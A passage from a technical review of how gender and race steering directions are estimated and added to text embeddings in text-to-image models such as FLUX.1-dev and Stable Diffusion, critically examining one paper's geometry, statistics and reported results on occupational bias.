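If the gender direction is defined as female minus male, the male and female directions are exact opposites by definition. Trager and colleagues show that the same is true of any two-valued attribute whose vectors are measured from their midpoint, because the two vectors must then sum to zero. Whether male and female directions look opposed or similar therefore depends partly on the reference point.

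The embedding of a neutral prompt also may not be halfway between the masculine and feminine ones. Wu and colleagues found that neutral embeddings were slightly closer to masculine ones in three versions of Stable Diffusion. If the same holds for the ten occupations, adding g to the neutral average gives a point short of the female average along the gender axis, and subtracting g gives a point beyond the male average.

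### Why the male and female directions overlap

If a model represented each attribute independently, the directions for different attributes should be roughly at right angles, with cosines near zero. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested this by comparing their directions with one another. They rejected independence because the male and female directions were positively correlated and the race directions formed correlated clusters.

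A positive correlation between "male" and "female" may seem odd, but s and g offer an interpretation. The dot product of the two directions is

(s + g) · (s − g) = |s|² − |g|²

If s and g are perpendicular, each direction has squared length |s|² + |g|², so

cosine = (|s|² − |g|²) / (|s|² + |g|²)

When s is twice as long as g, this gives a cosine of (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The two directions then look similar because s accounts for 80% of each one's squared length, even though g, the part that distinguishes them, has opposite signs in the two. The cosine is 0 when s and g are equally long and −1 when s is zero.

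The assumption that s and g are perpendicular makes little difference here. The dot product is |s|² − |g|² at any angle, so a positive cosine always means that s is longer than g. If the researchers first scale both directions to unit length, the resulting s and g are perpendicular. Without scaling, a modest difference in length has little effect, and the formula would be off by only about 1% at the length ratio that Wu and colleagues' cosines imply for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

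The positive correlation therefore means that the neutral average is further from the midpoint between the male and female averages than those two averages are. In this sense, "nurse" is not simply halfway between "male nurse" and "female nurse". By contrast, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports negative correlations when it measures sibling concepts, such as two kinds of mammal, from their parent concept.

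It is less certain what s represents. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön suggest shared content such as "human subject", but the neutral prompts already describe people. The direction could equally reflect the extra adjective, or the fact that the prompt specifies a gender at all. One could test this by adding an unrelated adjective, such as "tall", to the same ten prompts. If the resulting direction had a high cosine similarity with s, much of s would come from wording and not from gender.

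Some of the correlation may also come from the calculation itself, because both directions subtract the same neutral embeddings. If N, F and M had equal length and were all at right angles to each other, their endpoints would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from N to F and from N to M would then be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Zero is therefore a misleading benchmark for two directions that share a baseline.

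The usual benchmark doesn't correct for this because it assumes that the two directions have no common ingredient. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares its cosines with those between random directions, which average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. That standard deviation is about 0.036 for FLUX.1-dev's 768-dimensional pooled embedding, so even a small cosine would look significant.

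*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a similar problem with emotion directions in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for each one. With separate groups of speakers, two estimates of the "angry" direction had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". The equivalent check for gender would be to estimate the male direction from five occupations and the female direction from the other five, then compare their similarity with that of two estimates for the same gender.

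### Combining gender with race

If attributes added up, the direction for "black female" would equal the sum of the directions for "black" and "female". Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön compared such sums with directions estimated straight from prompts containing both words. The cosine similarity between each pair exceeded 0.87.

That is strong agreement, but the vectors are not close to identical. At a cosine of 0.87 they are about 30 degrees apart, and the part of one at right angles to the other is half its length. The shared baseline also contributes to the agreement. If the neutral, "black", "female" and "black female" averages were all at right angles and equal in length, the cosine would still be 0.58. The measured values are well above that, so the shared baseline doesn't explain all of the agreement.

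The researchers also generated 100 images per condition with the summed vectors and 100 with the directly estimated ones. For most groups, the share of images showing the requested gender and race differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two. Samples this small can't rule out somewhat larger differences. If the true rate were 90% for both, the difference between two samples would have a standard error of about 4 points.

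"Indian female" was an exception, with a lower success rate. The researchers attribute this to too few training examples or to errors by the classifier, which often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian in an earlier test. Classifier errors could lower the measured rate for both vectors, but they are a weaker explanation for a difference between the two unless the two sets of images look different.

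The sum of two unit vectors has a length of about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and is longer if the angle between them is smaller. Unless the researchers rescale the sum, the same α moves a prompt further with the summed vector than with a directly estimated unit vector.

### Weighting the examples

A plain average counts every occupation equally. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use a weighted alternative for language models. They give a model a sentence, ask which gender it describes, and calculate a disparity score, which is the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. Sentences that score above 0.05 form the female set, those below −0.05 form the male set, and the rest are neutral.

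For each gendered set, the researchers subtract the average neutral activation from each example's activation, then average the results, weighting them by the disparity scores. They scale the female and male averages to unit length and subtract one from the other.

Suppose two female examples have disparity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and activations of (4, 0) and (0, 2) after subtracting the neutral average. Their plain average is (2, 1), but weighting by disparity score gives (3.6, 0.2). The examples that the model associates most strongly with women contribute most to the female direction.

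The researchers subtract a neutral baseline (N) from the female (F) and male (M) embeddings, scale each resulting vector separately, and then subtract the male vector from the female one. Scaling gives the two genders equal influence even when one is much further from neutral than the other. Without scaling, the baseline would cancel out, because (F − N) − (M − N) = F − M.

Cyberey and colleagues also define "neutral" differently, calling an input neutral when the model's answer barely favours either gender. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön go by the prompt's wording, so a prompt about a mechanic counts as neutral even if the model strongly associates "mechanic" with men. Cyberey and colleagues' definition should bring the baseline closer to the middle.

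They compared their weighted vectors with plain differences of means in eight language models, using held-out sentences. The correlation between a sentence's position along the vector and its disparity score was higher with weighting in six models and the same in two. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98. When they used the vectors to reduce gender bias, the weighted ones left less bias in six models, the same amount in one and slightly more in Ministral-8B (0.07 compared with 0.05).

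The comparison somewhat favours the weighted method, because the disparity score both sets the weights and measures success. In most models the two vectors also came from different layers, so the weighting may not explain the whole improvement.

Using the method for image generation would require a new source of weights, because CLIP's text encoder does not predict a next word. A researcher could use a gender classifier's confidence on generated images, but would have to generate the images first. Weighting might make little difference when every prompt contains the word "male" or "female", because the scores would probably all be close to the maximum.

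### Principal components and learned directions

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP Based Image Editing* (Tanjim, 2024) proposes applying it to common gender words to find a gender direction in CLIP's text embeddings. Whether this gives the same direction as taking the mean depends on what the researcher subtracts first.

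*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, offers two versions. One analyses the differences between paired examples, and the other analyses both members of each pair, measured from their midpoint. Suppose four occupations give the differences (5, 3), (5, −3), (5, 1) and (5, −1), where the first entry is gender and the second is something specific to the occupation. The mean is (5, 0), which contains only gender.

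Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean before finding the direction of greatest variation. Subtracting the mean of these differences removes the constant 5, so the analysis returns the second axis, which contains no gender information. Im and Li point out that if all the differences were identical, no variation would remain and the answer would be undefined. The midpoint version keeps the gender shift because the two members of a pair lie on opposite sides of their midpoint, so in this example it correctly returns the first axis.

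Neither version determines which end of the axis is female, because a principal component and its negative fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* fixes the sign by checking which set of examples lies further along the direction on average. The component also has unit length, so the researcher must choose a scale separately.

Im and Li compared the mean of the differences with their principal components on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used two-option questions about seven behaviours, none related to gender, and tuned the steering strength for each method. The mean was more accurate on all seven. For refusing requests, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 64% for the principal component.

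Training the direction takes the most computation of the alternatives. Li and colleagues start from "a person" and adjust a vector until adding it makes Stable Diffusion's noise estimate match a guided estimate for "a male person". This fits the direction to how the image network responds, whereas the mean only matches embeddings to one another.

Evidence from language models suggests that such training can help. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that learned interventions tended to balance the intended effect against side effects better than methods without training, such as the mean and principal components. But any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects.

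## What happens to the people in the images when the direction is added?

Adding a gender direction takes one line of arithmetic between the text encoder and the image network:

new embedding = prompt embedding + α · direction

The sum can include several directions, each with its own α. Adding them takes negligible extra computation because the image network runs no more often than before. On one graphics card, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured 7.9 seconds per image with the addition and 7.8 seconds without it.

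### Drawing a direction at random for each image

Adding the same direction every time shifts every image toward the same gender. FLUX.1-dev already generates only women for "a photo portrait of a nurse", so adding the female direction leaves the count unchanged, while adding a strong enough male direction produces only men. To get a mixture, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön choose the male or female direction at random for each image, so about half the images receive each.

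This method assigns gender by a quota that the operator chooses, so a target of 30% men only requires sampling the directions in different proportions. The model's default doesn't change, and FLUX.1-dev goes back to generating women for "nurse" when the operator stops adding directions. High gender entropy in the steered images therefore shows that the directions control the gender of the people in them, but it does not show whether the model still associates nursing with women.

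A short formula shows when the quota works. Let q be the fraction of images that receive the female direction, F the fraction of those images that show a woman, and M the fraction of male-steered images that show a man. Then

female share = q · F + (1 − q) · (1 − M)

The model's default affects the female share only through the images that steering fails to change. With q = 0.5 and both directions always succeeding, the female share is 50%. If the female direction always succeeds but the male one succeeds only 60% of the time, and the other 40% of male-steered images show women, the female share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%.

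Drawing the direction at random also adds some noise. Among 100 fair draws, the number of male directions varies with a standard deviation of 5, so even perfect steering would give an average gender entropy of about 0.993. Scores of 0.99 and 1.00 are therefore equally good. In a picture of several people, one direction acts on everybody, so the draw balances gender across the set of pictures but not within each picture.

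Randomly adding "male" or "female" to the prompt would impose the same quota. The main experiment doesn't compare the two methods, although FLUX.1-dev followed the stated gender every time in the portraits used to check the classifier. One clear difference is that the strength of an added direction can vary continuously, unlike that of an added word.

### Balancing a population with a single shift

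In an earlier study, *Severity Controlled Text-to-Image Generative Model Bias Manipulation*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tried to balance the genders without a random draw, by finding one shift that would give equal numbers of men and women when applied to every image. A workshop version appeared as *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases Without Retraining*.

Adding averaged embeddings for "man" and "woman" to the prompt "a picture of a person" changed the people in 20 Stable Diffusion images from 5 men and 15 women to 10 of each. To compute the averages, the researchers took captions containing "person" from three collections of photo captions, replaced that word with "man" or "woman", and averaged the embeddings of each version from Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. They then varied the strength of each average from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 and tested all 121 combinations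 on the same 20 starting noises. Among the combinations that gave an even split, they chose the one closest to the original prompt, which had a strength of 0.15 for "man" and 0.10 for "woman".

When some starting noises are close to the boundary between producing a man and producing a woman, a single small shift in the prompt embedding can change the person's gender in those images and leave the other images alone. The starting noise still determines who appears in each image, so adding the direction is closer to changing the model's default than imposing a quota is.

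The evidence that it worked is weak, though. When Vice and colleagues used 100 starting noises instead of 20, the unshifted prompt already gave 50 men and 50 women. A model with no skew would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 about 4% of the time, so the shift may have corrected an unlucky sample, in which case it could unbalance a larger set. They didn't report a count for the tuned shift on new noises, and they searched through 121 combinations, which gave them many chances to get 10 out of 20 by luck.

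Their published formula adds to the doubt. It moves the embedding 15% of the way towards the "man" average and then adds 10% of the step from "man" to "woman":

0.85 · prompt + 0.05 · man + 0.10 · woman

This contains twice as much of "woman" as of "man", yet the proportion of men doubled. Either the software did something different from the formula, or the change had little to do with the gender content of the shift. Vice and colleagues note that the best strengths depend on how many starting noises they use. When they also balanced age and race, the proportion of men moved to 45% and then to 55%, each one image away from an even split.

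### How strong does the push have to be?

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön raised α from 0 to 5 for two occupations that were not among the ten used to build their directions. They pushed carpenters towards female and nurses towards male, and recorded the classifier's confidence about gender together with the Concept Coherence Score. Carpenters became female at an α of about 0.75, while nurses became male only at about 1.5. Coherence stayed high through both changes but fell sharply above 3, and in the sample pictures at α = 4 the depiction of the occupation was breaking down.

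They conclude that the embedding space is "locally linear" because the classifier's confidence kept moving in the intended direction as α rose. This is good evidence that the direction works predictably, but linearity also requires equal increases in α to have equal effects, and the sweep by Vice and colleagues suggests that they don't. Their sweep started from captions about a man and moved the embeddings towards "woman", where a strength of 1 covered the whole distance between the two averages.

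| Strength | Images classified as showing a woman |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 87% |
| 1.0 | 95% |
| 2.0 | 99% |

The proportion of women rose by only 18 percentage points over the first half of the distance, then by 64 over the next 0.3. This may be because each starting noise has its own tipping point, the strength at which the image changes from a man to a woman, and most of the tipping points are close together. The proportion of women at a given strength would then be the fraction of starting noises whose tipping point is below that strength.

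If this is right, a fixed shift gives an even split only within a narrow band of strengths that differs by occupation. A female direction tuned to balance carpenters would be far too strong for some occupations and too weak for others. Choosing a direction at random for each image works over a wider range of strengths, because each direction only has to be strong enough to take nearly all of its images past their tipping points. It can be much stronger than that as long as the images still show the occupation. The range for carpenters runs from somewhat above 0.75 to about 3, and the range for nurses starts higher.

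Prompts also respond differently to the same vector when the attribute is not gender. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, averaged the differences between 200 neutral prompts and versions with a particular emotional tone, and added the result to prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. One fixed vector was too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so the researchers trained a small network to rescale the vector's entries for each prompt. For a negative tone, this hardly changed the success rate (80%, compared with 82% for the fixed vector), but the pictures stayed closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.88 instead of 0.81. The method was designed to inject bias, which shows that adding a vector can introduce a bias as well as counteract one.

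### The main experiment

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used the same strength, α = 1.25, for every occupation in their main test. They generated 100 portraits for each of four occupations with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, first with no direction added, then with gender directions, and then with directions that combine gender and race. Race entropy is calculated like gender entropy, but a value of 1 means an even split among four categories.

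Each cell below gives gender entropy, race entropy and coherence, in that order.

| Model and occupation | Default | Gender only | Gender with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, firefighter | 0.50 / 0.17 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.08 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.82 / 0.61 |
| FLUX.1-dev, mechanic | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, flight attendant | 0.41 / 0.18 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.79 / 0.62 |
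| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 0.00 / 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.23 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.57 |
| SD 3.5 Large, firefighter | 0.10 / 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.36 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.91 / 0.62 |
| SD 3.5 Large, mechanic | 0.00 / 0.14 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.61 |
| SD 3.5 Large, flight attendant | 0.00 / 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.53 / 0.94 / 0.66 |
| SD 3.5 Large, nurse | 0.00 / 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.16 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.98 / 0.61 |

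Steering worked almost perfectly for firefighters and mechanics, the two occupations that the models draw as men. They scored at least 0.99 on both models with both kinds of direction. Steering worked less well for flight attendants and nurses, which the models draw as women. Flight attendants reached 0.99 on FLUX.1-dev, but the other six results were lower. The lowest was 0.39, for flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

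The quota formula turns these scores into an estimate of how often the male direction worked. Suppose half of the images received it and the other half, steered toward female, all showed women. The second assumption is likely to hold when the default is almost entirely women. The male direction's success rate is then twice the share of men in the whole set.

| Model and occupation | Directions | Men in the set | Implied success of the male direction |
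|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | Gender only | 37% | 74% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | Gender with race | 18% | 36% |
| SD 3.5 Large, nurse | Gender only | 25% | 50% |
| SD 3.5 Large, nurse | Gender with race | 28% | 55% |
| SD 3.5 Large, flight attendant | Gender only | 8% | 15% |
| SD 3.5 Large, flight attendant | Gender with race | 12% | 24% |

Each implied rate comes from about 50 male-steered images, so it is uncertain by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points either way. Even so, the shortfalls differ in whether drawing the male direction more often would fix them. For nurses on FLUX.1-dev with gender-only directions, the operator could reach an even split at the same α by drawing the male direction about 68% of the time. For flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, drawing it every time would give only about 15% men, so an even split would require a stronger or different direction.

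It isn't clear why the male direction is weaker in these cases. The size of the default skew doesn't fully explain it, because mechanics and flight attendants both had a default gender entropy of 0.00 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and ended up at 0.99 and 0.39. With only 100 images each, though, their default skews may have differed more than the measurements show. The pooled embedding isn't too weak in general on that model either. Adding combined directions changed the race of flight attendants nearly as intended, raising race entropy from 0.38 to 0.94, but the same additions at the same strength mostly failed to change gender, and about 88% of the flight attendants remained women.

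The unedited token vectors may preserve a flight attendant's gender more strongly than their race. Alternatively, the male direction may work poorly for occupations in which women are the default. Separate counts for the male-steered and female-steered images, at several strengths, would help distinguish these explanations.

Coherence changed little overall. The largest fall was from 0.69 to 0.61, for mechanics on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with combined directions. Mechanics were the only occupation whose score fell in all four comparisons. Steering may have removed some of the tools and overalls, or the question-answering models' own gender associations may have lowered the scores. The averages could also obscure larger effects because they combine male-steered and female-steered images. If the male-steered mechanics still scored 0.69, the female-steered ones would have averaged about 0.53.

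Some statements in the paper don't match its results table. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön write that mechanics' coherence falls to 0.55 under DebiasVL, a rival method, but the table lists 0.52 for DebiasVL and 0.55 for the method below it. They describe default race entropy as consistently below 0.22, which is true for FLUX.1-dev but not for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where it reaches 0.47. They also claim that combined directions outperform all other methods, but there are exceptions. For flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, a rival method did better on gender, scoring 0.67.

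A gender entropy of 0.39 can't come from 100 labelled pictures, because seven men would give 0.37 and eight would give 0.40. Perhaps the classifier found no usable face in some of the pictures, or the score is an average over smaller batches.

### Why are nurses nearly balanced below their tipping point?

The result for nurses on FLUX.1-dev conflicts with the sweep. If nurses turn male at an α of about 1.5, fewer than half of the male-steered nurses should be men at 1.25. Men would then make up at most 25% of the whole set, and gender entropy would be at most 0.81. The table lists an entropy of 0.95, which corresponds to about 37% men.

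This result is unlikely to be luck. If the male direction worked exactly half the time, fewer than 1% of sets of 100 would contain 37 or more men, even allowing for an uneven draw.

The figures would agree if the researchers had always added the male direction for nurses, because 37% men is an expected result below the tipping point. But if they had always added the female direction for male-dominated occupations, nearly all firefighters and mechanics would become women at α = 1.25, assuming they respond as carpenters do, and their gender entropy would be close to 0 instead of 1.00. The explanation works only if the researchers drew directions differently for different occupations, and they describe no such rule.

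The gap more plausibly arises because the sweep tracks the classifier's average confidence that a picture shows a woman, whereas the entropy is calculated from the labels it finally chooses. At intermediate strengths, many faces may be ambiguous. Suppose the classifier labels 74% of male-steered nurses "male" and is certain that the other 26% are women. Its average confidence in "female" would still be at least 50% if the male-labelled faces averaged about 32% or more. The nurses would then count as mostly men in the table but still appear slightly female in the sweep. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön don't state how many images they used at each strength, so the 1.5 may also be based on a small sample.

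The length of the directions could also matter. If the researchers scaled them to unit length in the sweep or the main experiment but not both, α = 1.25 would move the prompt embedding a different distance in each.

The result with combined directions fits the sweep better. Only about 36% of male-steered nurses were men, as expected somewhat below a tipping point of 1.5. The difference from the gender-only result, 18 men compared with 37, is too large to attribute to chance. Scaling may explain it, because a direction of fixed length that encodes both gender and race has a smaller gender component. If the two components were equally long and at right angles, the gender component would be about 71% of the total length, and an α of 1.25 would shift gender only as much as an α of 0.88 does with a gender-only direction.

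This account doesn't fully fit the results from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where the combined directions did slightly better on gender for both nurses and flight attendants. But those differences are only three or four images in 100 and could easily be due to chance.

A higher α might solve the problem for nurses on FLUX.1-dev, since images in the sweep stayed coherent until α reached about 3. The main experiment tested only 1.25, which is below the reported tipping point for one of its four occupations. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön later tuned the strength separately for each model in a method that steers each person in a picture individually.

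### How well does it carry over to new occupations?

Mechanics are among the ten occupations used to estimate the directions, although Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön present all four occupations in the main experiment as unseen. The difference between "a mechanic" and "a female mechanic" makes up a tenth of the female direction, so the test on mechanics uses a direction estimated partly from mechanics.

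The slip has a limited effect on the conclusion. Firefighters were new, and the results for them were as good as for mechanics on both models. But without mechanics, firefighters are the only male-dominated occupation left in the table, and the other two occupations are the ones the method had problems with. Dropping mechanics lowers the average gender entropy with gender-only directions from 0.80 to 0.73 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and barely changes it on FLUX.1-dev.

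Two tests outside the table give some further support. The researchers ran FLUX.1-dev on four more occupations, including carpenter and judge, and again found large gains in gender entropy. They also added directions from "a photo portrait of..." prompts to prompts with different wording, such as "a photo of a carpenter in their workshop" and one for an astronaut posing in a spacesuit. The images show varied people in the right settings, but there are too few for each prompt to establish a success rate.

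The result appears to depend on which occupations the direction is computed from. In a separate test with 200 images per setting, a direction from mechanics alone left carpenters 96% male, and one from childcare workers alone left 85% of flight attendants as their default gender. Directions from small sets that mixed male- and female-dominated occupations brought the genders close to parity. Four occupations were enough, and ten gave more consistent coherence, at about 0.71 for carpenters.

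The 96% share of men is surprisingly high. If half of the carpenters received a female direction taken from mechanics, that direction worked only about 8% of the time, although the ten-occupation version turns carpenters female at an α of 0.75. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön attribute the failure to associations that mechanics and carpenters share. In their figure caption, however, they call mechanics the "male source" for carpenters. If this means they added only the male direction, then 96% men is the intended effect, and the test provides no evidence about whether single-occupation directions fail.

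Source and test occupations also overlap in the researchers' later work. For their October 2026 paper, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön estimated directions from a new set of ten occupations and tested them on 30 that they describe as separate, but "librarian" is on both lists.

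## What changes when neutral embeddings are averaged over a group of prompts?

Averaging the neutral prompt embeddings of several occupations gives a group-averaged neutral embedding, which represents a person with an unspecified job rather than a nurse or a mechanic. Researchers can subtract this average from gendered embeddings to estimate a gender direction, and the result is usually the same as when they subtract each occupation's own neutral embedding. They can also generate images by adding the direction to the average instead of to the embedding of the user's prompt. Using the average this way has a much larger effect, because the average has lost most of the information about any particular occupation.

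### Subtracting the group average

Let Nₖ be the neutral embedding for occupation k and Fₖ the female one, with K occupations in all. Write N̄ and F̄ for the two averages. Then

(1/K) · Σₖ (Fₖ − Nₖ) = F̄ − N̄ = (1/K) · Σₖ (Fₖ − N̄)

Splitting the sum on the left into its female and neutral parts gives the middle expression. Subtracting N̄ from every Fₖ also subtracts N̄ from their average, which gives the expression on the right. The proof uses only addition, so it holds for any text encoder and for the male direction too.

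The two baselines do differ for a single occupation:

Fₖ − N̄ = (Fₖ − Nₖ) + (Nₖ − N̄)

The last term is a residual, the difference between the occupation's neutral embedding and the group average. The residuals of all the occupations add up to zero, so they disappear from the averaged direction.

An example with two occupations and two coordinates shows this. In each pair of numbers below, the first represents gender, with positive values meaning female, and the second represents occupation, with 1 for nurse and −1 for mechanic.

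| | Nurse | Mechanic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral embedding | (0.6, 1) | (−0.8, −1) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Female embedding | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Female minus own neutral | (0.4, 0) | (1.8, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| Residual | (0.7, 1) | (−0.7, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female minus group average | (1.1, 1) | (1.1, −1) | (1.1, 0) |

Both baselines give an averaged direction of (1.1, 0), which contains only gender. But the nurse's difference from the group average, (1.1, 1), also contains occupation. Adding it to the neutral mechanic gives (0.3, 0), which is more female but also halfway between mechanic and nurse in occupation. A direction estimated from one occupation therefore needs that occupation's neutral prompt as its baseline.

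The example also suggests that adding "female" should move a stereotypically male occupation further than a stereotypically female one, here by 1.8 compared with 0.4. Kuchlous and colleagues measured a weaker form of this pattern in CLIP. The cosine between the neutral and female embeddings was 0.919 for firefighters and 0.973 for nurses, which corresponds to distances of about 0.40 and 0.23 for vectors of length 1. Adding "male" moved nurses further than firefighters, by about 0.31 compared with 0.24.

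### When the choice of baseline matters

The equality depends on using the same occupations in both groups and weighting every occupation equally. If a researcher gives nurses three times the weight of mechanics, the differences from each occupation's own neutral embedding average to (0.75, 0), while those from the unweighted group average come to (1.1, 0.5). The residuals no longer cancel, so the second direction moves prompts towards nursing as well as towards women.

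This matters for methods that combine weights with a shared baseline, such as the one Cyberey and colleagues use for language models. Their examples are varied sentences with no matched neutral versions to subtract. If the most heavily weighted sentences about women mostly describe a particular trait or setting, that content can enter the female vector. Subtracting the male vector afterwards removes only what the two vectors share.

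Scaling each occupation's difference before averaging can also break the equality, whereas scaling the finished average to unit length preserves it, because both baselines have already given the same vector. In *FAIRT2V*, a study of gender bias in generated video, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) take the male–female difference for each of 16 occupations, scale it to unit length and weight it by the strength of the occupation's gender lean. The result is generally not parallel to the plain difference between the male and female averages.

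When no matched neutral examples exist for steering a language model, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) recommends subtracting the average activation of a general collection of text from the average for the examples of interest. Activations tend to share a large offset from zero, which would otherwise make up part of the examples' average. The subtraction improved steering overall, although not at every layer of the model GPT-J.

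*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses a related shortcut. Its baseline is the average of the whole dataset, including the examples that show the target behaviour. This makes the steering vector shorter but doesn't change its direction. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the vector is (1 − p) times the difference between the average of the examples that show it and the average of those that don't. If a quarter of the examples show the behaviour, the vector has three-quarters of its full length.

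Subtracting a general baseline cannot remove content that is more common in the target examples than in the whole collection. If all the female prompts in the example described nurses and the neutral prompts described both nurses and mechanics, the result would be (1, 1) − (−0.1, 0) = (1.1, 1). This is the nurse's direction, including its residual, and adding more female nurses to the data would not correct it.

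Examples can also be matched automatically. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation in a language model with the most similar negative one and takes their difference. Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative one, so the average of these differences may not equal the difference between the two group averages.

Nearest-neighbour matching could also fail for strongly stereotyped occupations. If the neutral mechanic were at (−1.1, −1), the female mechanic would be 2.10 units from it but 2.04 units from the neutral nurse. The search would then pair the female mechanic with the nurse and produce the vector (0.4, −2), which is mostly a change of occupation. Prompts written from a template avoid this risk because the researcher knows which neutral prompt belongs with which gendered one.

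### What counts as neutral depends on the group

The group average in the example has a gender coordinate of −0.1, not 0, because the mechanic embedding leans male more than the nurse embedding leans female. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes more generally that a neutral reference is the average of whatever examples the researcher collects and need not be zero.

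The choice of occupations therefore affects the lengths of the two gender directions. Suppose male embeddings have a gender coordinate of −1. With one nurse and one mechanic, the female direction has a length of 1.1 and the male direction 0.9. Adding a second occupation like the mechanic moves the neutral average to −0.33, which lengthens the female direction to 1.33 and shortens the male one to 0.67. Unless the researcher scales both to unit length, the male direction then moves prompts only half as far as the female one.

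Within a matched group of prompts, the direction is the same whether the researcher subtracts the neutral embeddings one by one or subtracts their average. Changing which occupations are in the group can change the direction.

### How many occupations are enough?

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön expected a direction from a single, strongly stereotyped occupation to represent the other gender poorly, and the results of their group-size test fit that expectation.

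| Source of the direction | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Carpenter | 96% male |
| Childcare worker | Flight attendant | 85% in one gender, almost certainly female |
| Mechanic, childcare worker, clergy and interior designer | Both | Close to an even split |
| All ten occupations | Both | Balanced, with more consistent coherence |

The researchers do not say which gender the 85% refers to. They describe flight attendants as initially biased towards female and "still 85%" afterwards, which makes sense only if the 85% were women. FLUX.1-dev produced about 92% women by default in the main experiment, so the direction from childcare workers may have had a small effect, but with samples of 100 and 200 images, a difference of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

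Men appeared in 15% of the images. If half of the images received the male direction and the female direction always gave women, then the male direction worked about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for the female direction from mechanics.

The researchers label mechanics a "male source", which probably means an occupation that the model draws as male, since they also describe the mechanic as "male biased". The 85% result also makes it less likely that the label means they added only the male direction to carpenters. By the same logic, they would have added only the female direction to flight attendants, which should have kept the share of women at or above the default of about 92%.

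#### Why the two-occupation example fails here

These failures do not follow from the two-occupation example. Suppose carpenters start at the mechanic's gender coordinate of −0.8, flight attendants and childcare workers start at the nurse's 0.6, and the model generates a woman whenever the coordinate is positive. The mechanic's female direction, 1.8, would move carpenters to 1.0, and the childcare worker's male direction, −1.6, would move flight attendants to −1.0. Choosing the male and female directions equally often should therefore have balanced both populations.

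In the example, steering would instead fail when the source and target have opposite stereotypes. The nurse's female direction is only 0.4, so adding it would move carpenters from −0.8 to −0.4 and leave them male. If the researchers scaled every direction to unit length, even this problem would disappear, because all the female directions in the example would become (1, 0) and the choice of source occupation would make no difference.

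Two assumptions in the example could be responsible. One is that every female prompt has the same gender coordinate. In a real encoder, "female" might have too little effect next to "mechanic". The CLIP cosines for firefighters and nurses show no sign of this, since "female" moved the firefighter embedding further than the nurse embedding. But the cosines measure the total movement, not how much of it was along the gender axis.

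The other assumption is that subtracting the occupation's own neutral embedding leaves only gender. The difference between "female mechanic" and "mechanic" may also include something specific to female mechanics, which matched wording cannot remove. Lee and Kim found cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.85 between the gender offsets for different occupations in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gives a rough idea of how large this occupation-specific part is.

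Suppose that each single-occupation difference has length 1 and that every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ. Each difference then consists of a common part of length √ρ and a specific part at right angles to it, of length √(1 − ρ). If the specific parts are also at right angles to one another, averaging K differences keeps the common part and reduces the squared length of the specific part to (1 − ρ)/K. The cosine between the average and the common direction is therefore

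√(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K))

| Occupations averaged | Cosine with the common direction, ρ = 0.7 | Cosine with the common direction, ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few occupations, which fits the finding that four were enough for an even split. It also fits the researchers' suggestion that averaging over ten occupations reduces leftover noise from individual professions.

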